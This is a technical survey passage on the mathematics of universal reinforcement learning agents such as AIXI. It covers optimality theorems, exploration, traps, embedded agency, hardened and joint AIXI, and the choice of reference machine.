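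Hutter's main example of a class that meets the condition is ergodic Markov decision processes, worlds with finitely many visible states in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. The rival acts at random for a while, estimates how each action changes the state, and then follows the best policy for its estimates. In a lifetime of m steps, it can take about m^(2/3) random actions. The average loss per step from exploring and the error in the estimates then both shrink like m^(−1/3). In a lifetime of one million steps, the rival takes 10,000 random actions and loses an average of around 0.01 per step, times a constant that depends on the environment.

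With discounting, the result for these processes requires an effective horizon that grows without limit, so that a period of exploration becomes negligible compared with the future the agent takes into account. Geometric discounting, the usual choice in reinforcement learning, keeps the horizon fixed and so doesn't meet this requirement. The class of all computable environments doesn't meet the theorem's condition either, so the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI.

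### A Bayes-optimal agent that stops exploring

In 2010 Laurent Orseau refuted Hutter's conjecture. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is even weakly optimal in all computable environments, and the key idea was that AIXI eventually stops exploring. In 2013 Orseau returned to the problem for agents whose horizon is a computable function of time.

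1. Choose an environment in which a familiar action pays a moderate reward, while trying something else costs reward and never pays.
2. Show that after enough failures the agent expects less from another try than the try would cost. It then makes a last try at some step T and never makes another.
3. Construct another environment that is identical until after step T, and in which the neglected action pays more from then on. The agent's history is the same in both environments, so it behaves the same way and never finds the higher reward. The new environment is computable, because its program only has to contain the number T.

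Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a small numerical example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A risky action yields 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the risky action always yields 0, and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each switching step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its discount factor is 0.9.

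If the agent never tries the risky action, its value is 0.5. If it tries it at step 0, it has a 1/4 chance of finding a reward of 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and can go back to the safe action, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The value of trying is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.59, so a Bayes-optimal agent explores early on.

Suppose the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing. This refutes every switching step up to 100 and raises the probability that the action never pays to 102/103. Even if another try were sure to succeed under all the remaining hypotheses, it would be worth only 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.46. This is less than 1/2, so the agent never tries again. If the true switching step is 200, it keeps collecting 1/2 forever when it could have had 1.

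The agent can give up much earlier than step 100. Another try is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 1 in 11, and a single failure at step 8 or later lowers the chance below that. So the agent makes at most nine failed tries, and in every environment where the switch comes after its last failed try, its average gap tends to 1/2.

The agent's decision is correct given its prior, since there is nothing to find in 102 cases out of 103. Asymptotic optimality also requires the agent to do well in the remaining case. Other priors can make AIXI stop exploring much sooner, and some specially designed priors keep it on a bad policy from the start.

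### Which guarantees are possible for which discounts

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent, Bayesian or not, could do better. They considered all deterministic computable environments and, at first, only deterministic policies.

"Asymptotically Optimal Agents" (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves that, for every computable discount function, no policy is strongly optimal, meaning that its value converges to the optimal value in every computable environment. In an environment where "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0, with a discount factor of 0.9, pressing down three times in a row lowers the value by more than 0.13, so a strongly optimal policy must stop doing it after some step T. A second environment is the same except that, after T, the third consecutive press of down and every later press of down pay 1. Pressing down repeatedly after T is then worth 0.9² = 0.81. But the policy never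 presses down three times in a row after T, so it can't detect the difference, and its value stays at 1/2 or below.

They also proved that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. The proof resembles Putnam's argument about prediction. For any such policy, one can construct an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent departs from the policy and 0 otherwise. This environment is computable because the policy is. An agent following the policy always gets 0, although a reward of 1 is available at every step.

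For incomputable policies, the answer depends on the discount. If step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), not even weak optimality is possible. Half of the remaining weight at step t then lies beyond step 2t, so the agent's planning horizon grows in proportion to its age. The agent may therefore have to explore from step t to step 2t to reach a reward. If it repeatedly explores for such long blocks, it spends a fixed share of its life on them, and its average gap from the optimal value doesn't vanish. If it stops, one can construct an environment, as before, in which exploring for one more block would lead to a reward.

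An agent can learn to act well under geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's agent goes through a list of all the environments, picks the first one that fits its history, and acts optimally for it. At each step n, with probability 1/n, it begins a burst of random actions that lasts log n steps. If log is the natural logarithm, these bursts take up about a hundred of the first million steps. They must grow longer so that they eventually cover any fixed horizon. If the agent settled on a wrong environment and kept losing reward because of it, infinitely many bursts would begin when the loss was substantial. With two actions and a horizon of h steps, each of these bursts would have a chance of about 2^(−h) of following the truly optimal policy, so one would eventually follow it and rule out the wrong environment.

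The random bursts can be replaced by a fixed random-looking sequence, which makes the agent's policy deterministic. The paper expresses doubt that a computable policy with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal in all these environments, but does not prove that none can.

### Thompson sampling and recoverable environments

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between uncertain options, achieves optimality in mean in noisy environments as well. In the version studied in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior distribution, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again. AIXI instead averages over its hypotheses before it acts. In the example with the risky action, the Thompson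 sampling agent would keep trying that action, because hypotheses with a later switching step always retain some posterior probability and the agent will eventually draw one.

The theorem holds for every countable class that contains the true environment, and for every discount function. The proof relies on the fact that a Bayesian's predictions about its own behavior converge to the truth. Each hypothesis that keeps some posterior weight also keeps some chance of being drawn, so its best policy is part of the agent's own behavior. The surviving hypotheses must therefore come to agree about what each of these policies would earn. Let ρ be the environment drawn and μ the true one. Late in the agent's life, and with high probability, these relations hold:

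best value in μ ≈ value in ρ of μ's best policy ≤ best value in ρ ≈ value in μ of ρ's best policy

So the policy that the agent follows is nearly the best for μ, even if ρ is not μ.

The gap goes to zero only in mean because the agent commits to a plan for a whole horizon. Leike and colleagues give an example in which the agent occasionally begins a two-step detour that might lead to a higher reward. After the first step, turning back would be best in the true environment, but the agent takes the second step because it is still following the plan for the environment it sampled. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap is then at least 0.045, and this happens infinitely often with probability 1.

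From optimality in mean, Leike and colleagues also derived a guarantee about undiscounted reward from the first step on. For this they had to exclude traps. They call an environment recoverable if an agent that has followed any policy whatever up to step t, and then switches to the optimal one, can expect nearly the same value as if it had acted optimally all along:

sup over π of | E[V* at step t after acting optimally] − E[V* at step t after following π] | → 0

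Here V* is the best value available from the history reached. The two doors violate the condition because V* is 1 behind one door and 0 behind the other. In a recoverable environment, any policy that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret, provided that the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

Under geometric discounting, recoverability is hard to satisfy. The horizon stays fixed, so the reward lost to a mistake must keep shrinking even though the agent has the same number of steps to recover. Even simple worlds where the agent can always return to where it was fail this condition. They satisfy it if rewards are weighted in proportion to e^(−√t)/√t, because the horizon then grows like √t and the agent has more and more time to undo a mistake. At step 10,000, about the next 940 steps carry 99 percent of the remaining weight,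 and at step one million, about the next 9,200 do.

### Exploring for information

Thompson sampling explores only policies that would be optimal under some hypothesis. Another approach is to explore where the agent expects to learn most. Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old probabilities of the hypotheses to the new ones. An agent that considers two hypotheses equally likely and learns which is true gains one bit. The expected total over the agent's lifetime cannot exceed the entropy of its prior, so if that entropy is finite, the information it can still expect to gain shrinks toward zero.

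BayesExp, which Lattimore developed in 2013, adds periods of exploration to a Bayes-optimal agent. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter) describes it as behaving like AIXI until the information it expects it could gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time. It then spends one effective horizon gaining as much information as it can. BayesExp is weakly optimal in noisy computable environments if the horizon grows more slowly than time. This result and the impossibility result for horizons that grow in proportion to time nearly settle which discounts allow weak optimality.

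Whether any policy could be strongly optimal remained open until 2019, when Cohen, Catt and Hutter, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, presented an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length m, each planned to maximize the expected information gain. At every step it continues or begins a given m-step expedition with probability

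min { 1/(m²(m+1)), η · expected information gain }

where η is a constant. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The fractions ensure that the probabilities never add up to more than 1. Inq doesn't commit itself to finishing an expedition, and must decide to go on by chance at each step. A three-step expedition has a probability of at most 1/36 per step, so Inq completes a given one at most about once in 47,000 attempts. This is slow, but it avoids the commitment that costs Thompson sampling strong optimality.

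Because the information to be gained is finite, the total probability of exploring tends to zero. If even the most informative expeditions are expected to yield almost no information, so is every other course of action of the same length, and the mixture therefore predicts the results of all of them almost correctly. The Bayes-optimal action is then nearly the best one in the true environment. So Inq's gap tends to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, if its horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting. This doesn't contradict the 2011 theorem, whose proof needed a fixed step T after which the policy never completes a certain block of actions. Inq has no such step, because its probability of exploring tends to zero but need never reach it.

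Cohen and colleagues left open whether strong optimality is possible for agents whose horizon grows without limit, but tentatively suspected that it is not. Inq's predictions converge at any fixed distance ahead, but the distance that matters may grow faster than Inq can learn to predict that far. Inq is also incomputable, as is every strongly optimal policy for this class.

An approximation of Inq that plans six steps ahead was tested on square grids where a single cell gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling. When Thompson sampling draws a world in which the reward is more than six steps away, the reward is beyond its planner's range and it moves at random. Good exploration in these grids means little more than visiting new cells, so the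 experiment is only a mild test of Inq's advantage.

### Exploration in a world with traps

Leike and colleagues remarked that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because a trap might contain hidden treasure. Cohen and colleagues proved a precise version of this claim in 2020. They assume that the true environment offers no heaven, meaning that the agent's value eventually stays at least some fixed distance below its maximum of 1. Individual rewards may still equal 1 infinitely often.

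A strongly optimal agent must try every computable course of action, of any length, infinitely often in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose instead that the agent keeps finding itself at the edge of a cliff but jumps only finitely many times, perhaps never. There is a computable environment identical to the true one except that the next jump after those leads to reward 1 forever. The agent's history is the same in both. In the alternative environment, jumping would have a value of 1 every time the agent stands at the edge, while the agent's actual value stays below 1 by some margin. Because this gap doesn't vanish, the agent is not strongly optimal. The same argument applies to the other courses of action and recurring situations.

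If each jump has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, the probability of surviving a thousand jumps is at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and it approaches zero as the jumps continue. The theorem is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if no recurring situation is left in which some fixed course of action would cause it with at least some fixed probability. For weakly optimal agents, a slightly weaker version holds, in which the event may remain accessible in situations whose share of the agent's time approaches zero.

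For the agent's destruction, the theorem implies that the agent is either destroyed or permanently loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, and compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who isn't allowed a pen. That description is more debatable than the theorem, because an agent that had made its surroundings permanently safe would also be unable to destroy itself, without being incapacitated in any ordinary sense. But the agent can't count on reaching such a state before one of its experiments kills it, and asymptotic optimality gives it no reason to try.

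The authors apply their conclusion to BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling. They describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, as Aslanides and colleagues also did, but Leike and colleagues had proved only that it is optimal in mean and had left weak optimality open. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, again calls it optimal in mean. The difference matters little here, because the same problem arises for Thompson sampling without relying on either form of optimality. An environment with heaven at the bottom of the cliff keeps its posterior weight until the agent jumps, so the agent will eventually sample that environment and jump.

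The argument holds however improbable heaven is, because asymptotic optimality requires success in every computable environment, however small its weight. A Bayes-optimal agent instead weighs the chance of heaven against the harm of the fall. This is why AIXI may survive the cliff, and also why it misses the reward in Orseau's example. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. This caution makes Bayes-optimality a better goal only if the prior is good. If the prior favors the hypothesis that jumping brings reward, AIXI jumps at the first opportunity. Besides settling for Bayes-optimality, one can assume that there are no traps, as recoverability does, or give the agent outside information about them, for example from a mentor to whom it can defer.

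### Guarantees for finite times

None of these theorems limits how badly an agent can do in any finite period. An agent that acts at random for its first trillion steps and like Inq after that is still strongly optimal. Hutter warned in 2000 that asymptotic theorems about learning are often too weak to be useful in practice.

Hutter's example, in which only one of many actions is rewarded, rules out a bound like Solomonoff's that is proportional to the environment's complexity. Any bound that covers all computable environments must grow at least exponentially with their complexity. If the first mistake can be permanent, as with the two doors, the loss in reward is unbounded. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates of convergence are probably impossible for classes of environments this large.

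Exploration that helps in the limit can also lose the agent a lot of reward before then. Leike and colleagues describe a set of n slot machines with n + 1 arms each. On every machine, the first arm pays 1 − ε, one other arm pays 1, and the rest pay 0. The agent doesn't know which machine it faces. If ε is small, a Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first arm. Thompson sampling tries the other arms until it finds the one that pays 1, which takes n/2 attempts on average. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 10 units of reward in the first thousand steps, and Thompson sampling loses about 500.

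Finite-time bounds exist for narrower classes, such as Hutter's rate of m^(−1/3) for a finite set of ergodic Markov decision processes. Leike and colleagues proposed looking for rates in other specific classes, and Cohen and colleagues hoped to bound Inq's regret in ergodic classes. Neither project covers an agent that must act well early on and cannot assume that it can recover from its mistakes.

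## AIXI as part of the world it acts in, since 2011

In the theory of traps, an agent that jumps off a cliff may lose all its future reward, but it keeps choosing actions. AIXI's policy is a mathematical function from histories to actions. The environment supplies the function's input and receives its output but cannot change the function itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. A robot's computer, however, is a physical object in the world the robot acts in, so it can overheat, break, or be reprogrammed by someone else.

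Dualism enters AIXI's formula in two places. First, the mixture ξ takes actions as given, so its hypotheses don't have to explain where actions come from. Second, taking the maximum over each later action amounts to assuming that the agent will pick the best action when that step arrives. AIXI can expect something like death, because a program in the mixture may describe a world where, after some event, no action has any effect and the reward is 0 forever. But it cannot expect that damage to the device computing its choices will make it choose badly later.

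### Four separate complaints

Critics often treat several complaints about dualism as one, though they call for different remedies. The best known is the anvil problem, the worry that a robot running AIXI would see no danger in dropping an anvil on its own computer and might do it to find out what happens. A broader complaint is about self-modification. An agent whose program is stored in the world can rewrite it, as can other people, but AIXI cannot predict how it would behave with different code. Real agents are also smaller than their world, so they cannot hold a complete model of it, let alone of every world they consider possible. Finally, AIXI does not account for its own computation. It has immediate access to all the consequences of its hypotheses, so it never has to decide what to think about or guess the result of an unfinished calculation.

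Unlimited computing power would help with size and with unfinished calculations, but an anvil could still crush the computer. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) attributes the corruption of an agent's code to side channels, which are ways the environment affects the agent other than through its percepts, rather than to limits on computation. AIXI's power also prevents it from including a second AIXI among its hypotheses, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats as a failure to model embedded agents.

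### Agents that the environment can rewrite

In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring began to remove the separation between agent and environment. One of their papers defined an optimal self-modifying agent whose source code is part of the environment. Another paper at the same conference, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, let the environment both read and change the agent's program. This makes the agent mortal, since the environment can replace its program with one that does nothing.

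Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, did the same for memory. They showed that in certain environments only truly random behavior is optimal. Suppose, for example, that an agent must press left once and right once, in either order, and the environment erases its memory in between. A deterministic agent makes the same choice both times and always fails, while one that flips a coin succeeds half the time.

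The most thorough version is the model of Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, which they build in two stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory are in the environment, but an unlimited outside device still computes what the code does. At each step, the current program πₜ proposes a successor, and the environment decides which program πₜ₊₁ the agent actually gets. The value of a program therefore includes the value of whatever replaces it:

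V(πₜ) = E[ γₜ · uₜ + V(πₜ₊₁) ]

Here uₜ is the utility at step t, which takes the place of reward. Unlike AIXI, such an agent can in principle predict that people will upgrade its code. But for any such agent, there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1, so no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. Lattimore and Hutter's earlier construction worked only against computable policies because the environment had to compute the agent's next action, whereas an environment that can read the agent's program only has to recognize it.

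In the second stage, the environment also computes the agent. Separate actions and observations disappear, and π₁, π₂ and so on are the successive contents of the part of the world that the utility function looks at:

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ], summed over πₜ

The distribution ρ represents what we know about the universe. The best agent is the initial program π₁ of at most l bits that has the highest value. AIXI's formula contains a maximum for every future step, but this one contains only a maximum over the initial program. The laws of the environment determine everything after that. Orseau and Ring conclude that the only genuine choice belongs to the programmers, who are also part of the environment.

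They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbors. With l = 10,000, the agent's designer can set the cells in a 100 by 100 square. The utility is 1 as long as a pattern inside the agent, its "heart", stays intact, and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can come from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, so the agent may need to detect gliders and move out of their way. Nothing in the square has to represent the utility function, and the agent may leave the cells where it started.

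This model covers all four complaints, since the agent can die, its code can change, its initial size is limited, and it gets only as much computation as its world provides. However, the equation ranks programs but doesn't show how the best one works. Orseau and Ring say that the best program will deal with self-reference to whatever extent its environment makes worthwhile. They also acknowledge that we know far too little about ρ. If ρ described one known grid with certainty, the best square could be one that makes a fixed series of dodges, timed to the approaching gliders, and cannot learn. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), object that the model defines an agent's intelligence through a superintelligent designer who looks at the universe from outside, which an agent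 inside the universe cannot do.

### Self-trust and choice from the inside

Demski and Garrabrant wrote their survey at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that made agents of this kind central to its research. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) had already used a model similar to Orseau and Ring's to study how such an agent could reason about its own future behavior. Their agent approves a change to itself only if it finds a proof that the change is, in a certain sense, safe.

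An agent that relies on proofs must decide how far to trust a successor that does the same. Löb's theorem states that if a formal system can prove "P is true if this system can prove it", then the system can prove P. A system that accepts this quoted statement for every P, and so trusts all its own proofs, can therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. An agent that trusts too much may approve obviously bad changes, but with too little trust it cannot approve even obviously good ones.

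A separate problem from trust in proofs is that an agent might want to change its goals. Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. Such an agent, if it values clean floors, will not make itself value dirty ones, because it can foresee the dirt and dislikes it now. This condition assumes that the agent can predict its modified self. AIXI Labs, a safety organization that announced its launch in July 2026, still lists how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve as an open question.

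*Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Demski and Garrabrant regard AIXI as a good theory of Alexei and want an equally good one of Emmy. They call an agent like Emmy embedded and list four complications. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. It also becomes unclear what choosing the best action means, because she takes only one action, and that action is a fact about the world that she might be able to deduce.

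Their main example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and looks for a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Suppose such a proof exists. The agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. So if the statement is provable, it is true. The agent's formal system can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove the statement itself. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

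AIXI does not have this problem. Its hypotheses take actions as free inputs, so ξ assigns probabilities to the percepts that would follow any action, including actions AIXI will never take. Dualism gives every option a well-defined consequence, and a theory that abandons dualism has to define these consequences in some other way.

A different problem is that an agent smaller than its world may have no hypothesis that describes the world correctly. A Bayesian agent's beliefs can then oscillate forever, its probabilities can be systematically off, and it can get causal relations wrong. The universal distribution still predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, but the known optimality results for AIXI's actions assume that the true world is in its class of hypotheses. The world may even react to the agent's beliefs. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone who maps a road under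 construction while the builders read the map and build the road so as to make the map wrong. AIXI reaches its decisions by being far larger than the world it models, so a smaller agent needs a different method, not an approximation of AIXI. This objection is separate from AIXI being too slow to run, since theorists often study methods that nobody will run.

Wyeth, who otherwise defends AIXI, has come to agree that the theory falls short on computation, because AIXI would have no use for a calculator or a scratchpad and so cannot explain when an agent should use one. Wyeth considered a version of AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a limited reasoner, but concluded that AIXI is so powerful that this setup leaves little of interest to study. Wyeth also thinks MIRI is asking for a great deal, however, since a full theory of efficient embedded agents would be close to a blueprint for superintelligence.

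Two other frameworks are designed for agents that cannot fully model their world or finish every calculation. In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. For example, a hypothesis can require every even bit to copy the odd bit before it while leaving the odd bits unspecified. Such a partial description can be correct even when the world is too complex to describe in full, although planning for the worst case can make the agent overly cautious. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a computable procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as prices, and no trader with an efficiently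 computable strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. It can therefore assign sensible probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations, including its own, but it is far too slow for practical use and is not a theory of action. Wyeth has come to find infra-Bayesianism more promising, but warns that a superintelligence might use better algorithms than those infra-Bayesian theorists have analyzed.

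### Whether AIXI would drop the anvil

Nobody has proved that the anvil problem follows from AIXI's mathematics. AIXI has no hardware to crush, because no computer can run it, so the question is about approximations. Wyeth concedes that one can't assume AIXI would learn to protect itself, but argues that this doesn't prove it would destroy itself. A good approximation would form accurate beliefs about the machine it runs on. It might notice that its motors stop responding whenever the machine loses power, and infer that it would get no more reward if the machine were crushed. A hypothesis in ξ can express this rule about the motors, even though none represents the machine as computing the agent's choices.

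This reply refutes the claim that AIXI must destroy itself, but it does not establish that an approximation would be safe. The agent's prior determines whether it learns enough from milder damage to avoid the anvil. An agent whose prior favors a large reward under the anvil will drop it on itself, as with Cohen and colleagues' cliff. Hutter has argued that dualism need not be fatal, since people long believed in an immaterial soul and mostly avoided destroying themselves. But people also feel pain, which warns them of damage long before they have a theory of the body. Engineers could imitate pain by lowering the reward when sensors detect damage, but the safety would then come from the engineers' knowledge rather than AIXI's.

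Damage that alters the agent's decisions is harder for AIXI to deal with. Nate Soares of MIRI described a box that holds ten prizes. An agent may take one, or crack the box open with a heavy computation and take all ten, but a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot. Wyeth does not find this a convincing failure of AIXI, because an approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations can learn how they affect the box, just as it learns the effects of other actions. Wyeth suggests changing the example so that the heat makes the computer carry out actions the agent did not choose. In Samuel Alexander's simpler version, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer.

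Suppose the robot earns 0.6 per step outside such a room. Inside, the action "grab" earns 1 and "drop" earns 0, but half the time radiation turns one command into the other. AIXI is defined as the best policy for ξ, which determines its actions only after histories it could have produced itself. The obvious extension to other histories takes the recorded actions as given. In the robot's record, every "grab" earned 1 and every "drop" earned 0. This fits the hypothesis that grabbing always earns 1, and no hypothesis in ξ has to account for why the robot dropped things, so the robot doesn't learn that its commands can be flipped. It keeps returning to the room, planning to grab and expecting to earn 1, but earns 0.5 on average.

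Wyeth and Hutter devised another extension, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. At each step, it replaces the recorded actions in its history with the ones it would have chosen, which it recalculates from the beginning using only the percepts. The robot then finds that it meant to grab every time but was rewarded only half the time. It learns that grabbing in this room is worth 0.5 and stays outside.

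A theorem makes this precise. Let f give the probability that each action actually occurs, given the intended action and the history. Let μ_f be the environment that first applies f to the agent's action and then responds as μ would. Hardened AIXI, acting in μ while f corrupts its actions, receives every sequence of percepts with the same probability as an uncorrupted AIXI in μ_f. Their values are therefore equal:

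V(hardened AIXI under corruption f, in μ) = V(AIXI, in μ_f)

If f and μ are computable, μ_f is one of AIXI's hypotheses, so AIXI can learn the damage like any other rule of its environment.

The theorem also means that hardened AIXI shares AIXI's limitations. It learns to predict the corruption it has experienced, but it is not guaranteed to foresee a kind that it can experience only once. Wyeth proposes that engineers tamper harmlessly with the computer before they give the agent any powerful tools. The agent could then learn that physical changes to the computer alter what it does, and infer that dropping an anvil on the computer would too. This is plausible for an agent that prefers simple laws, but the argument depends on the prior and has not been proved. The method also requires an intact memory of past percepts, which Orseau and Ring do not assume in their work on memory.

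Approximations of AIXI face a further problem because their choices improve as they get more computing power. When such an agent recalculates its earlier choices, it may find better ones and mistake its former errors for corruption. It might then conclude that acquiring more computing power prevents corruption. Wyeth has not been able to determine whether this would happen.

### Joint AIXI

Hardened AIXI still chooses its actions from outside the world. A more radical change is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same means as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI applies the universal distribution M to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. The probability it gives to the next percept is

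M(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ) = M(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) / M(a₁e₁…aₜ)

It then plans as AIXI does, alternating between maximizing over actions and summing over percepts, but it uses these probabilities instead of ξ's. Researchers had generally assumed without proof that this would not work. That assumption motivated MIRI's reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can include agents like itself.

In joint AIXI, the weight of a hypothesis ν after the action aₜ is

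w(ν) · ν(a₁e₁…aₜ) / M(a₁e₁…aₜ)

In joint AIXI, a hypothesis also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions well, while in AIXI only its predictions of percepts count. This makes joint AIXI a form of evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what one would expect after learning that one had taken it, whereas causal decision theory considers only the action's effects.

The difference can be large. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that nearly always takes the left path and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path gives a reward of 0.5 and the right path 1 if the circuits are sound, and both give 0 if they are damaged. The agent assigns damage a probability of 1 percent, and expects to go right with probability 0.001 if it is sound and 0.5 if it is damaged. AIXI would ignore its expectations about its own action,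 value the right path at 0.99 and the left at about 0.5, and go right. Joint AIXI would treat going right as strong evidence of damage, raising the probability of damage to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83 percent. The right path is then worth only about 0.17, so the agent goes left and never finds out that it was wrong. M gives every finite history a positive probability, so joint AIXI never has to divide by zero, but its expectations about unusual actions can still be unreasonable.

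An agent can also get useful evidence from its own actions. Wyeth suggests that this evidence should affect how the agent plays against copies of itself. If two identical programs must each decide whether to cooperate, either program's choice is good evidence about the other's.

Wyeth and Hutter examined whether joint AIXI can learn the simplest environment that responds to actions, which has two actions, 0 and 1, no observations, and a reward equal to the action. They proved that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to all the correct rewards so far tends to zero. This follows from Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's theorem on copied bits, in which the probability of the correct bit falls short of 1 by a fixed margin infinitely often. If the margin is 0.1, a hundred such steps multiply the total probability by at most 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.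 AIXI's ξ contains this environment as a hypothesis, so the probability it gives to the correct rewards never falls below a fixed positive value. Joint AIXI's mixture therefore does not dominate ξ.

Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that ξ does not dominate joint AIXI's mixture either, because learning from actions should sometimes improve predictions. The conjecture is still open. They found a third mixture that dominates both. It uses the predictions about percepts from each of joint AIXI's hypotheses, but updates the hypotheses' weights only according to how accurate those predictions are. However, its components may lack lower semicomputability, a property that the theory of M relies on.

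The negative result depends on an adversary that chooses the actions. The damaging sequence has to be incomputable, because otherwise the whole history would be computable and Solomonoff's theorem would guarantee convergence. A deployed joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence. In this environment the best policy is to press 1 at every step, and if the agent settles on that, its history becomes computable and its predictions converge. The errors also may not affect its choice, because they consist of missing probability rather than belief in the wrong reward. An agent that looks one step ahead will still press 1 as long as it considers 1 more likely than 0 to yield reward. But since joint AIXI's policy is incomputable, no theorem guarantees that it will behave well in this or other reasonable environments.

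Normalization removes the failure for deterministic environments. If Solomonoff's normalized predictor replaces M, the probability it assigns to the correct percept tends to 1 in every deterministic lower semicomputable environment that never stops responding, whatever the agent does. Such an environment must be computable, because a program can find the next percept by waiting until the approximation from below reveals it. The positive theorem on selected bits therefore applies.

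The question is still open for environments with any randomness and for stochastic rules on selected bits. Wyeth and Hutter would like fast convergence along the agent's own path in all lower semicomputable environments, which AIXI gets from ξ. Even with that result, joint AIXI would predict only as well as AIXI, and it could still go left forever because it would never observe what happens on the right.

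## How the choice of programming language shapes the agent, since 2015

Every agent described so far depends on a choice of reference machine, which is in effect a programming language. In 2009 Hutter expected AIXI to be essentially the same agent whatever the choice, though he had no proof. When he ranked the 28 problems in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* by importance, he put AIXI's dependence on its parameters last. In 2015 he and Leike proved that the choice of machine can determine almost everything the agent does.

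### Why prediction tolerates any language

The invariance theorem limits how much two universal machines, U and V, can disagree about the complexity of a string:

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c, for every string x

The constant c depends on the two machines but not on x. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) sketches the standard proof. Because U is universal, some string q makes it simulate V. Putting q in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for x on U, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of q. Swapping U and V gives the other half of the inequality.

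Changing the machine multiplies or divides a hypothesis's prior weight, 2^(−K), by at most 2^c, where K is the hypothesis's complexity and c is the length in bits of the interpreter needed to translate between machines. Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error of prediction grows by about 0.35 for each bit of complexity, so a 100-bit interpreter adds at most 35 to the bound over an infinite sequence of predictions.

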